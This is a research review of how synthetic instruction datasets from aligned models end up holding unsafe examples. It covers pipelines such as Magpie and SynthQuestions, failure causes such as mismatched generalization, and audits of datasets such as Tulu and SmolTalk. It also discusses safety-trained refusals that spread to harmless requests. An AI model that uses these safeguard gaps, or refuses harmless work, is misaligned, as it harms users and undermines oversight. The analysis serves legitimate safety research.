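# Unsafe content in synthetic instruction data from aligned language models, and how far generation rules and human review limit it

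## How aligned models are used to write instruction data

Synthetic instruction data consists of instructions and responses that a language model, called the generator, has written. Developers use this data to train the student, which can be another model or the same one. The generator is usually an aligned model, which developers have already trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. It writes mostly harmless text, but developers generate examples by the million, and if 1 percent of a million examples are harmful, the dataset contains ten thousand harmful examples.

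### Instruction tuning and safety training

*Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) divides the making of a language model into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from huge amounts of unlabeled text. In post-training, developers adapt it to particular tasks and to what users want.

A model fresh from pre-training is bad at taking instructions. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, gave plain GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a set of tasks and found that it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and ran on past the point where it should have stopped. Instruction tuning is the standard remedy. Developers collect pairs of an instruction x and a response y, and adjust the model so that it gives y a higher probability when x comes before it. In the notation of *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training minimizes the average, over all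 pairs in the dataset, of

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the response and π is the probability the model gives it. Nothing in the expression measures whether y is true or safe. The student learns to imitate whatever response the dataset holds.

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Models need this separate training because optimizing for helpfulness alone can make them comply with harmful requests more often, as Kim and Kim (2026) explain in *Refuse without Refusal*. Some developers use reinforcement learning, in which human ratings of the model's outputs steer further training. Others mix harmful prompts paired with refusals into the instruction data and keep the same loss. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives a rule of thumb from earlier work that about 5 percent refusal pairs is often enough for a model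 to respond safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts.

### Why developers let a model write the data

Human-written instruction data is expensive, and the best of it is private. Xu, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Magpie* (2024) that Meta published the weights of its Llama-3-Instruct models but not the data it aligned them with. Outside developers can still run the models and collect the output.

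Generating instruction data with aligned models is inexpensive. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) paid less than $500 for the 52,000 examples in *Alpaca*, or about a cent each. A year later, Xu and colleagues put their cost per thousand examples at $0.12 with a small generator and $1.10 with a large one, or roughly $1,460 for their four million raw examples. Having a person read an example costs far more than generating it, which affects later decisions about checking.

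*Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) adds that a developer can tailor generated data, for instance by including more of an under-represented language, and can avoid using real people's personal information.

The datasets are also large. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe of the open model Olmo 3, reports 2.1 million examples in the fine-tuning stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) also lists about 1.1 billion tokens of synthetic instruction data in a 100-billion-token stage before post-training. Developers may combine data from several generators, so a student model can pick up traits from more than one of them. For instruction following alone, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combines about 230,000 responses from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with 64,000 from a DeepSeek model, on top of data from an earlier project.

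### Expanding a few human-written seeds

Self-Instruct, the method of Wang and colleagues, begins with 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote by hand, each with one worked example. At every step the pipeline draws eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two from earlier model output, and puts them in a prompt for the generator to continue. The generator writes new instructions. A second prompt sorts these into classification tasks and everything else, because the next step differs. For most tasks the generator writes an input and then the output. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to fit, since otherwise the inputs lean toward one label. (For a task about detecting grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences.)

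Filters then drop new instructions that overlap too much with existing ones or mention things like images or graphs. They also drop malformed examples. The remaining instructions and examples join the pool, and the process repeats. The final pool had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples.

These filters catch repetitive and malformed output, but none of them checks for harmful content. The original Self-Instruct used plain GPT-3, which had no safety training, so it is only a precursor to using aligned models to write instruction data.

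To build Alpaca, Taori and colleagues kept the 175 seeds but generated the data with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model already trained to follow instructions. Stanford's notes on the code list the other changes: a new prompt spelling out the requirements, twenty instructions per request, no separate treatment of classification, and a single worked example for each instruction. They then trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on the data. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, the resulting model won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89, which partly explains why the recipe spread. Taori and colleagues wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures. The content filter they describe covered the public demo, which they later closed, partly because the filter was not good enough.

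### Sampling the user's turn from an empty template

Magpie uses neither seeds nor a written request. Every conversation given to a chat model follows a fixed format, its chat template, in which special markers show where the user's and the assistant's turns start. The user's message normally goes between these markers. Xu and colleagues give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because the model works by continuing text, it generates something a user might plausibly type. The text it generates before its end-of-sequence token becomes the instruction. The same model then receives that instruction in the full template and generates the response.

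Xu and colleagues used this method to generate three million examples with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3-Instruct and one million with the 70-billion-parameter version. It is not clear why the method works so well. It works even on models whose developers left the instructions out of the loss, so that training rewarded only the responses. Xu and colleagues guess that such models still keep an implicit memory of what instructions look like, but they do not pursue the question further.

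A developer can steer Magpie with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as a description of a mathematics chatbot. Xu and colleagues advise against using one by default because in their test a general-purpose system prompt produced easier, lower-quality instructions. Magpie's default form therefore has no written prompt that could contain a rule about harmful content. *Instruction Mining From Images* (2026) applies the method to pictures by having the model view an image, write a user's question about it and then answer the question.

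### Writing instructions from web documents

In *From Real to Synthetic*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SynthQuestions from web pages to get instructions closer to what people need from an assistant.

They first prepared demonstrations. They cleaned 1.92 million conversations from seven existing datasets, which left 690,000. Llama-3-70B-Instruct then scored each opening instruction on seven criteria, and they kept the 29,000 with full marks. For each of these, they fetched a relevant web page and had the model invent a user and a motive that would connect the page to the question.

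The pipeline generates instructions in the reverse order, starting with a web document. Guided by the demonstrations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct describes someone who might be reading the document and why, then writes the question this person would ask an AI assistant. In one published example, the document is an abstract about genetic testing of thyroid samples, the imagined user is a medical researcher, and the question is how to design a diagnostic tool with fewer false negatives. Zhu and colleagues dropped instructions that scored below three out of seven and kept the best in each topic, up to one million.

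Under the published prompts, questions should be specific, complex and hard for the most capable AI. Neither the writing prompt nor the scoring prompt mentions safety. The source document restricts the subject the generator can write about, but doesn't prevent risky questions. For example, a medical page leads to a medical question, which some model then has to answer.

### What unsafe content looks like in a dataset

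People use "unsafe" for several quite different things here.

Developers deliberately produce training examples that pair a harmful instruction with a refusal, even though a search for alarming words would flag them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* includes 4,000 safety examples meant to teach refusal, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to write refusals to 200 harmful instructions. Minimizing the loss on such pairs raises the probability that the model will decline similar requests.

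Such data can still make a model refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary pairs and 256 safety pairs, varying only the wording of the refusals. When the refusals gave a stock apology and then an explanation, the student complied with 39 percent of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. When they gave only the explanation, it complied with 71 percent. Removing the apology left compliance with harmful requests at 2 percent on one benchmark and raised it from 2 to 6 percent on another. Refusals also need to be mixed with similar harmless requests. The training mix in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) includes short benign requests phrased like the harmful ones, because otherwise short task requests would appear almost only with refusals.

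Pairing a harmful instruction with a compliant answer is plainly bad, because training on the pair makes the model more likely to comply, and the pair may also contain harmful information. Such an answer has one legitimate use, in preference training, where the developer supplies two responses to one prompt, labeled "chosen" and "rejected", and trains the model to favor the chosen one. *How I Aligned Your Model* uses a refusal as the chosen response and an unsafe completion as the rejected one. If someone removes the labels and uses the rejected text for ordinary instruction tuning, it trains the model to comply with harmful instructions.

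Quality filters can worsen the balance between refusals and compliant answers. Xu and colleagues suggest using a reward model's score to remove poor responses, including refusals. That is sensible for a dataset meant to teach helpfulness, but such a filter would tend to discard refusals and keep fluent compliant answers.

A harmless instruction can also get a dangerous answer, such as a confident but wrong reply to an ordinary question about a medicine or a household chemical. Guard models (the classifiers described below) often label such answers "specialized advice", which Xu and colleagues describe as covering financial, medical and legal advice, as well as claims that dangerous activities or objects are safe. The category is awkward because it can include both sound and harmful medical advice.

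Finally, a dataset can pass a trait of the generator on to the student even if every example reads as harmless, so a filter that checks examples one at a time will miss it.

### Measuring it

A million examples are too many for people to read, so developers run a guard model over them, a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe under a list of harm categories. Xu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both used versions of Meta's Llama Guard. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a newer model from Alibaba that gives a risk category, a confidence score and a written explanation. The evaluation in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) covers both prompts and responses. The distinction matters when the generator properly refuses a harmful request, because a guard model that checks the prompt will flag the example, while one that checks only the response should not.

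The flagged rate is the share of examples a guard model labels unsafe. The residual unsafe rate is the true share of unsafe examples left after the developer's safeguards. How closely the flagged rate matches the residual unsafe rate depends on the guard model's recall, the share of unsafe examples it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of safe examples it wrongly labels unsafe.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples, 1,000 of them truly unsafe, and the guard model has a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent.

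| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 800 | 1,980 | 2,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 97,020 | 97,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The flagged rate is 2.78 percent, nearly three times the true 1 percent, and most of the flagged examples are safe. If the developer deletes everything flagged, 200 unsafe examples remain among 97,220, a residual unsafe rate of about 0.21 percent. If the false-positive rate is lowered to 0.1 percent, the guard model flags 899 examples and the flagged rate falls to 0.90 percent, below the true rate, but the same 200 unsafe examples remain. The flagged rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much unsafe content remains after deletion.

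### Where a safeguard can act

A generation constraint is any limit that a developer sets before the generator writes anything. It can be a banned or required topic, a fixed source text, a fixed format, or a high-level rule, which states a general principle such as avoiding harmful content without naming specific cases. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a more detailed constraint for sensitive prompts. Its developers specify in advance whether the response should point to help such as a crisis line, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer only the harmless part of the request.

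An automatic filter follows generation. *Nemotron 3 Super* and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) both report running a safety classifier over the responses, even though the prompts had already steered the generator toward safe responses. Zhu and colleagues said they would remove potentially harmful content before releasing SynthQuestions.

Human review comes last and, because of its cost, usually covers only a sample. For Self-Instruct, one author checked 200 randomly drawn instructions, each with one worked example. The instruction described a valid task in 92 percent of cases, the output was correct and acceptable in 58 percent, and every part passed in 54 percent. The review had no separate question about harm, so a competent answer to a harmful request could have passed.

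## Why a safety-trained model can still write unsafe data

An aligned model may write unsafe data even though it declines most openly harmful requests. This can happen for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same dataset. Most of the evidence is indirect because it comes from tests of chat models and studies of memorization, few of which involved a pipeline that produces instruction data.

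### Writing the user's turn and answering it

In ordinary use a person writes the request x and the model writes the response y. The probability a model gives to the whole exchange is a product of two parts:

π(x, y) = π(x) · π(y | x)

Safety training acts mainly on π(y | x), the probability of response y given request x, by making refusal more likely when x is harmful. It does not directly lower π(x), the probability that the model writes the harmful request itself when it fills in the user's side. Magpie's generator samples each instruction from π(x), so refusing isn't really an option because there is no request yet to refuse.

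*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a plainer account of the same theory, post-training promotes the Assistant's helpful responses and suppresses its harmful ones. The user is a different character, so safety training should change it much less, though this is an inference from the theory and Marks, Lindsey and Olah did not measure it.

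There is better evidence about what a generator writes in the user's place. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues sampled a million texts from OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public, beginning at the start of the user's turn. They used a numerical measure of similar meaning to find each text's closest match in the post-training data, and many samples were near copies of training examples. In a smaller comparison, samples that began with the user marker scored 0.892 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.857 for samples that began with only a general start-of-text token. This supports the guess by Magpie's developers that chat models keep some memory of the instructions they were trained on.

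Refusal training needs harmful requests, so post-training data usually contains some, and a generator that recites its training prompts may recite those too. Barbero and colleagues did not measure harm, so we can't tell from their work how often this happens. It may also matter less than it sounds, because if the same model then writes the response, it will probably refuse, as it learned to, and the pair is a normal safety example. The result is worse if the model fails to recognize that the request is harmful.

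Training a model on responses also changes the user turns it writes, because the same weights produce both. Barbero and colleagues saw this in a model trained by reinforcement learning. The model was never rewarded for reproducing the training questions, yet the probability of it generating some of them rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

Models also keep some assistant habits when they write as users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) asked assistant models to play the user in a conversation and found that they stayed cooperative and tidy. GPT-4o's opening messages scored 74 percent on a measure of varied wording, against 94 percent for real users, and models that were better assistants were worse at imitating users. Some of the assistant's caution may carry over too.

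But an assistant prompted to write like a user is still responding to a request. This is true in Self-Instruct and Alpaca but not in Magpie, so the explanation is strongest for Magpie and much weaker for pipelines that explicitly prompt the model to write instructions.

### Tasks that safety training did not cover

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for a gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers. Pre-training uses much more text than safety training, and more varied text, so the model gains abilities that its safety examples don't cover. Given an input that is familiar from pre-training but unlike anything in safety training, the model may carry out the task without its usual caution. Wei and colleagues argue that making models bigger won't close the gap. The gap may even widen, because a bigger model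 gains new abilities that the safety data must also cover.

Generating instruction data plausibly falls into this gap. A prompt asking for twenty varied tasks, or for a question that a reader of some web page might ask, does not resemble the requests a model learns to refuse. The request itself is also harmless, so any harm is in the text the model produces.

Wei and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 with deliberate attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, whereas a developer building a dataset wants safe output. The idea helps identify where a model's caution could fail, but the experiments don't show how often it would fail for such a developer.

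In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) combined each of 1,357 harmful passages, in ten categories, with nine tasks that are harmless in themselves, such as translating or summarizing the passage. They ran every combination on nine models and labeled the responses with OpenAI's moderation classifier. Averaged over the models, translation gave harmful output for 51 percent of the passages, summarizing for 40 percent, and writing posts on the passage's topic for only 7 percent.

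If the models had responded only to how harmful the passage was, the rates should have differed less between tasks. Part of the difference arises because a faithful translation has to contain whatever made the original harmful, while a new post on the same topic can leave it out. The classifier is also imperfect, with about 80 percent accuracy on human-labeled responses. Even so, the experiment shows that aligned models processed harmful material because the instruction around it looked routine. A model generating instruction data from documents is in roughly the same situation.

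### Output without the chat template

Developers normally introduce the chat template in post-training, the same stage in which they train the model on refusal examples. Without the template, pre-training may have more influence on what the model writes.

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, ran the largest test of this. They gave 16 models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families 36 topic-neutral prompts, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", without the chat template, and collected 16,000 samples from each model. With the template, models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted. Without it, they kept writing, on subjects from cooking to law. About half of the GPT-OSS output was programming or mathematics, Llama leaned toward literature, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

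In a side experiment, Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time. With the template, most answers called time a river or a weaver. Without it, the metaphors varied much more. The request was the same in both cases, so the template was evidently narrowing what the models wrote.

The clearest safety problem appeared in repetitive text. About 6.8 percent of the samples repeated a phrase over and over, and the repeated phrases sometimes included email addresses or links to social media accounts. Kwon and Zou put the rate of such phrases at 0.78 percent for Llama and 0.35 percent for Qwen. Many of the links were dead or invented, but one Llama sample contained Facebook and Instagram links that led to real personal accounts when the researchers checked in January 2026.

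Kwon and Zou looked through a subset of the samples by hand, removed sensitive words by exact matching, and warned that harmful or offensive text might remain. They did not run a harm classifier. Their study therefore shows that output changes a great deal without the template and can contain personal information, but they don't report whether it is also more violent or dangerous. A dataset builder would also catch much of this particular text with an ordinary repetition filter.

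*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) provides some older evidence on safety itself, from fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat with five templates. Safety got worse with all five, but chat-format templates were generally safer than plain-text ones. The result comes from one small model, tested after fine-tuning had already made it less safe.

Magpie falls in between, because it uses the full template only for responses. If the template matters for safety, the instructions should be more likely than the responses to contain unsafe content.

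### Sensitive topics in seeds and source documents

A generator that works from web pages also takes on their subjects. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted three million pages from three large web collections. They called a page toxic if it promoted harm or gave instructions for it, and topical if it discussed harm neutrally, as a news report on violence or a medical page about self-harm does. Toxic pages made up 2.1 to 4.1 percent of the pages, depending on the collection.

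The topical pages may matter more. They made up 3.4 percent of Common Crawl, which is close to the raw web, and 10.6 percent of FineWeb, a collection filtered for quality. Quality filters discard shopping pages and keep pages on news, health and law, so a developer who filters for quality ends up with a larger share of sensitive pages. GPT-4o classified the pages. Its 87 percent precision for toxic pages was measured on a test set where such pages were far more common than on the web, so the true toxic share could be somewhat lower.

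Chu and colleagues found that models turned harmful passages into harmful text at a rate of 7 percent in topic writing and 51 percent in translation. If 4 percent of a dataset's source pages were toxic and the generator turned them into harmful text at rates in this range, between 0.3 and 2 percent of the examples would be harmful. This rough estimate is probably too high, because an uncensored model had written the passages in that study specifically to be harmful, and because writing a question about a page, as the SynthQuestions generator does, seems closer to topic writing than to translation.

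A harmless source can also lead to harmful text. Mendu and colleagues had six models without instruction tuning continue the openings of web passages. When the opening was not toxic, the models still wrote a toxic continuation about 12 percent of the time. The researchers cut the passages at the riskiest point, and an aligned model would presumably do better. With aligned models, the more likely problem is bad specialized advice, such as a wrong dose for a medicine that a respectable page describes.

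Seeds work in a similar way. Self-Instruct keeps prompting the generator with instructions from its pool, so subjects in the pool tend to spread to new instructions. The style of an opening also affects the subject. When Kwon and Zou used article-style openings, such as "This article presents," the models wrote more about medicine and biology than after other openings, although the phrase mentions neither.

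### Data that is supposed to contain harm

Developers sometimes want harmful text because they need examples of dangerous requests to train and test a guard model. Examples of refusals also have to include a request to refuse. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), for instance, prompts a model to turn potentially harmful text into a dialogue in which the user makes a problematic request and the assistant politely declines.

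Borderline data is harder to get right. To stop a model from refusing too much, developers use requests that look harmful but are not. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) includes a prompt for generating them, which says that each request must carry some risk and ambiguity "while remaining fundamentally harmless." If the generator makes a request slightly too risky, the request becomes harmful, and the developer may then pair it with a helpful answer.

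Models can also write unsafe responses. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a dataset for training guard models, reports that an older model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, complied with so many harmful queries that the data had too few refusals. The dataset therefore includes 5,200 more examples from a newer model, Gemma-2-27B, which was explicitly instructed not to engage with the harmful queries.

Recent, capable models can also write harmful text. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 23 frontier models studied produced harmful content.

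This explains the unsafe text in safety datasets, where it is labeled as unsafe, but it explains little of the unsafe text in a general-purpose dataset such as Magpie's, unless someone mixes in safety data and loses the labels.

### Small rates in large datasets

Even a rate of 0.1 percent leaves about 1,000 unsafe examples in a million, and a developer who tries out the generator on a small scale could easily see none. For a set of prompts where prompt i has a probability pᵢ of producing unsafe output, the chance of at least one failure is

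1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every pᵢ is 0.1 percent, a trial of 100 prompts has less than a 10 percent chance of producing at least one failure, while a trial of 10,000 prompts is almost certain to produce one.

Real prompts vary in risk, which makes small trials even less informative. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of an unsafe response for each prompt in large sets and found that much of the risk often lay in the few riskiest prompts. The highest probability rose predictably as they added prompts. From 900 prompts, they forecast the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86 percent of their misuse tests. A full dataset is therefore likely to include prompts riskier than any in a small trial.

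Jones and colleagues were studying deployed chatbots, and the prompts in those misuse tests came from a model they had asked to seek dangerous information, so an ordinary data pipeline should have much lower rates of unsafe output. In a large dataset, a rate too low to notice in testing can still leave thousands of bad examples, but the size of the dataset doesn't explain why the model writes them.

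### Are newer models safer?

The objection that much of this evidence concerns old models, and that developers have since improved safety training, has some merit for direct requests. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5, a figure that Wei and colleagues cite.

For harmless tasks on harmful text, the record is mixed. These are the average shares of harmful responses that Chu and colleagues found:

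| Model | Harmful responses |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.9% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 43.8% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 8.7% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.3% |

Meta's models improved, while OpenAI's improved and then got worse. Llama 3 8B, which wrote most of Magpie's examples and the questions in SynthQuestions, has the lowest rate. It dates from 2024, so an older generator isn't necessarily a worse choice, at least by this measure.

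This is only one measure, and a high score partly reflects policy. Content moderators and historians have good reasons to want ugly text translated, so a developer may decide to allow it. A newer model could therefore refuse more harmful requests and still process more of the harmful material that users give it. Greater capability doesn't seem to help by itself, either. Ma and colleagues found that more capable models covered a wider range of harmful topics. Their output also tended to be more severe, but that link could be due to chance (p = 0.149). Newer models seem to handle direct harmful requests more safely, but the data they generate probably still needs checking.

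Better training would address some of these causes more than others. Mismatched generalization looks the most fixable, because a developer can add data-writing tasks to the safety examples. The template should matter less if pre-training also includes refusals, which is the idea behind *Safety Pretraining*. Harmful requests that the model writes in the user's turn are harder to prevent, because it has to recognize such requests to refuse them, and extra refusal training gives it more examples to reproduce.

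Safety training the generator doesn't change the source documents, although a better model might handle the bad ones more carefully and give fewer wrong answers about medicines. Developers will also still need harmful samples for their guard models. A lower rate of unsafe examples reduces their number only if the dataset doesn't grow to match. If the rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 percent while the dataset grows from one million examples to ten million, the dataset still contains about 1,000 unsafe examples.

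## How much unsafe content audits of released datasets found

Audits of released instruction datasets give a rough idea of how much unsafe content results from these causes. In five large datasets, guard models flagged between 0.7 and 4.3 percent of the examples. In each of the three datasets with published category figures, most of the flags were for specialized advice. The other categories together made up 0.2 to 0.7 percent of the examples, or roughly 2,000 to 7,000 per dataset.

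These figures come from three papers. Xu and colleagues (2024) checked their two Magpie datasets, and Zhu and colleagues (2025) checked SynthQuestions. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compared Tulu-3-SFT-Mix (Tulu) and SmolTalk, two popular open mixtures that other groups built from many smaller datasets.

| Dataset | Generator | Examples checked | Guard model | Flagged rate | Specialized advice | All other categories |
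| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magpie-Air | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3 million | Llama Guard 2 | 0.87% | 0.64% | 0.24% |
| Magpie-Pro | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1 million | Llama Guard 2 | 0.65% | 0.45% | 0.21% |
| SynthQuestions | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (questions) | 1 million | Llama Guard 3 | 4.32% | 3.60% | 0.72% |
| Tulu | Several models and human writers | 911,782 | Llama Guard 2 | 2.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
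| SmolTalk | Several models | 1,024,791 | Llama Guard 2 | 0.9% | Not reported | Not reported |

Xu and colleagues say only that less than 1 percent of each Magpie dataset may be harmful. The Magpie totals in the table are the sums of their category figures.

### Magpie and SynthQuestions by category

The guard models sorted the flagged examples into these categories, shown as percentages of the whole dataset:

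| Category | Magpie-Air | Magpie-Pro | SynthQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialized advice | 0.636 | 0.446 | 3.60 |
| Non-violent crimes | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.068 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Intellectual property | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.158 |
| Privacy | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| Sexual content | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.059 |
| Sex-related crimes | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
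| Suicide and self-harm | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Violent crimes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Hate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.036 |
| Defamation | – | – | 0.151 |
| Elections | – | – | 0.098 |
| Others | 0.062 | 0.036 | – |

Magpie-Air has about 26,000 flagged examples, of which 19,000 are specialized advice and 7,100 are in other categories, including about 1,100 that concern indiscriminate weapons. Magpie-Pro has about 6,500 flagged examples, including 2,100 outside specialized advice.

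SynthQuestions has 43,200 flagged examples, of which 36,000 are specialized advice. That leaves 7,200, but the other twelve published categories add up to about 7,050. The difference may come from rounding or from a category missing from the published list. Zhu and colleagues correctly write that each of these twelve categories is below 0.2 percent, but together they make up about 0.7 percent of the dataset.

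The two Magpie datasets make the cleanest comparison, because Xu and colleagues used the same method, the same guard model and nearly the same sampling settings for both. Magpie-Pro, which came from the larger generator, had the lower flagged rate. Without specialized advice flags, the gap is small, at 0.24 percent for the smaller generator and 0.21 percent for the larger one. This is partly because Magpie-Pro has almost three times the rate of intellectual property flags, which may be due to its higher share of creative writing tasks. Without intellectual property flags as well, the rates are 0.21 and 0.13 percent. This is weak evidence that larger generators produce safer data, because it comes from a single pair of models from one family.

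The gap between Magpie and SynthQuestions is widest for child sexual exploitation. The Magpie figures round to zero, while SynthQuestions has about 360 flagged examples. Its questions are based on web pages, which include court reports and child-protection advice, and a question about such a page could be flagged without being abusive. Someone would have to read the flagged examples to determine whether they are abusive.

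The data a developer trains on may differ from the data behind either set of figures. If Zhu and colleagues deleted everything flagged before releasing SynthQuestions, about 957,000 examples would remain. Xu and colleagues write that their filtering technique can identify and remove harmful examples, but none of the eight measures they list is a safety label. The measures cover length, task type, quality, difficulty, repetition and reward scores. A developer who uses one of their ready-made filters would still need to run a guard model separately. The category figures cover only the four million Magpie examples from Llama 3, while the Magpie family has grown to over 11.4 million examples, with generators such as Qwen2 and Gemma 2.

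### Tulu and SmolTalk

Tulu and SmolTalk are harder to interpret because each combines data from many sources. Tulu's developers filtered existing collections and then used GPT-4o to write prompts for skills those collections covered poorly, including safety.

About 12 percent of Tulu comes from general collections in which people wrote the prompts. The largest is WildChat, with 94,000 examples of real conversations between users and OpenAI's models. Another 10 percent comes from Aya, a multilingual collection written by volunteers. So at least a fifth of Tulu has human-written prompts, and any harmful requests among them are not evidence of what an aligned model writes on its own.

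Another 12.2 percent of Tulu, about 111,000 examples, comes from three safety datasets: CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The guard model flagged 2.6 percent of Tulu, or about 23,700 examples. All of these could have come from the safety datasets if it flagged about a fifth of their examples. Djuhera and colleagues don't give flagged rates by source, so we can't tell whether this happened.

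Llama Guard 2 appears to have passed most of the safety data, since the total is low and flagging all of that data would have put Tulu's rate above 12 percent. It may have accepted the refusals as safe or missed disguised harmful requests. Some of the requests may also have been harmless.

SmolTalk has much less human-written text than Tulu. Two fifths of SmolTalk comes from an improved version of Magpie with a stronger generator, and another 18 percent comes from three datasets that its developers generated with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Djuhera and colleagues class 3.3 percent of SmolTalk as safety data, but all of that comes from the Smol-Constraints subset, which seems to be mostly about following constraints on an answer's form. Because SmolTalk has so little safety data, its 0.9 percent rate of unsafe content is probably a better guide to ordinary synthetic data than Tulu's 2.6 percent.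 It is also close to Magpie-Air's rate under the same guard model.

Djuhera and colleagues think most of the flags are false alarms, and they give one example from each mixture. In Tulu, Llama Guard 2 flagged an answer containing medical advice that looked harmless. In SmolTalk, it labeled a request for help programming a casino-style game as non-violent crime. Both examples are convincing, but they can't show what the other 33,000 or so flagged conversations are like.

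They also describe the flags as spread evenly over types of task, which doesn't fit their figures. In SmolTalk, the guard model flagged 2.6 percent of information-seeking conversations, nearly three times the overall rate. These conversations make up about a fifth of the dataset, so they must contain roughly three fifths of its flags. Most questions about health, law and money would be of this type, so specialized advice may be the largest category of flagged content in SmolTalk too.

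The labeling process failed on about 3 percent of Tulu, or 27,600 examples, which is more than the number flagged. Long conversations and badly formatted output from the labeling model caused failures, so there's no particular reason to think the unlabeled examples are worse than the rest. But they make the 2.6 percent figure less exact.

The flags had almost no correlation with the quality of the prompt or the response, so keeping only the highest-quality examples would probably not remove much of the flagged material.

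### Whether specialized advice should count as unsafe

The rate of unsafe content in SynthQuestions is 4.32 percent if it includes answers that users need to judge carefully, and 0.72 percent if it doesn't. Zhu and colleagues prefer the lower figure because they don't consider these answers "directly harmful."

There is a good case for keeping flagged examples, because people often ask assistants about symptoms, contracts and taxes, and correct answers are useful. Deleting all 36,000 flagged examples from SynthQuestions would remove much of its medical, legal and financial material, and a student model trained on the rest might be worse at those subjects.

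The argument relies on a careful user who isn't there during training, when the student model learns a wrong dose the same way as a right one. Someone who later asks the model about a medicine may not know enough to notice the error. This category also includes false claims that something dangerous is safe, which can hurt someone directly. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the dataset for hallucination, meaning invented or unfaithful content, so nobody knows how many of the 36,000 answers are correct.

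In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 534,000 medical questions and answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote all the answers and nearly two thirds of the questions. One clinician reviewed 60 items from an earlier version of the set and found unsafe recommendations in four (6.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 16 percent). Six items had factual errors. The clinician rejected ten of the 60.

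Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues then changed the pipeline to prevent the errors the clinician had found. They regenerated answers that had been cut off, and dropped multiple-choice questions if the model never reached the reference answer in eight attempts. To check the new version, they had two language models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, judge about 200 examples from each of its four parts. These are the shares that each model marked as unsafe:

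| Part of the dataset | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemma-4-31B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing public questions | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| New questions modeled on them | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Questions written from clinical guidelines | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| New, deliberately tricky patient cases | 14.0% | 6.5% |

Weighted by the size of each part, the overall rate was about 2.2 percent with Gemini as the judge and 4.3 percent with Gemma. The two judges disagreed a lot about individual parts, and each found only two of the four unsafe recommendations in the clinician's 60 items. Still, both found the lowest rate in the public questions and higher rates in the questions written by gpt-oss-120b. Both also found higher rates in the guideline questions than in the public ones, so using a trustworthy source document did not solve the problem.

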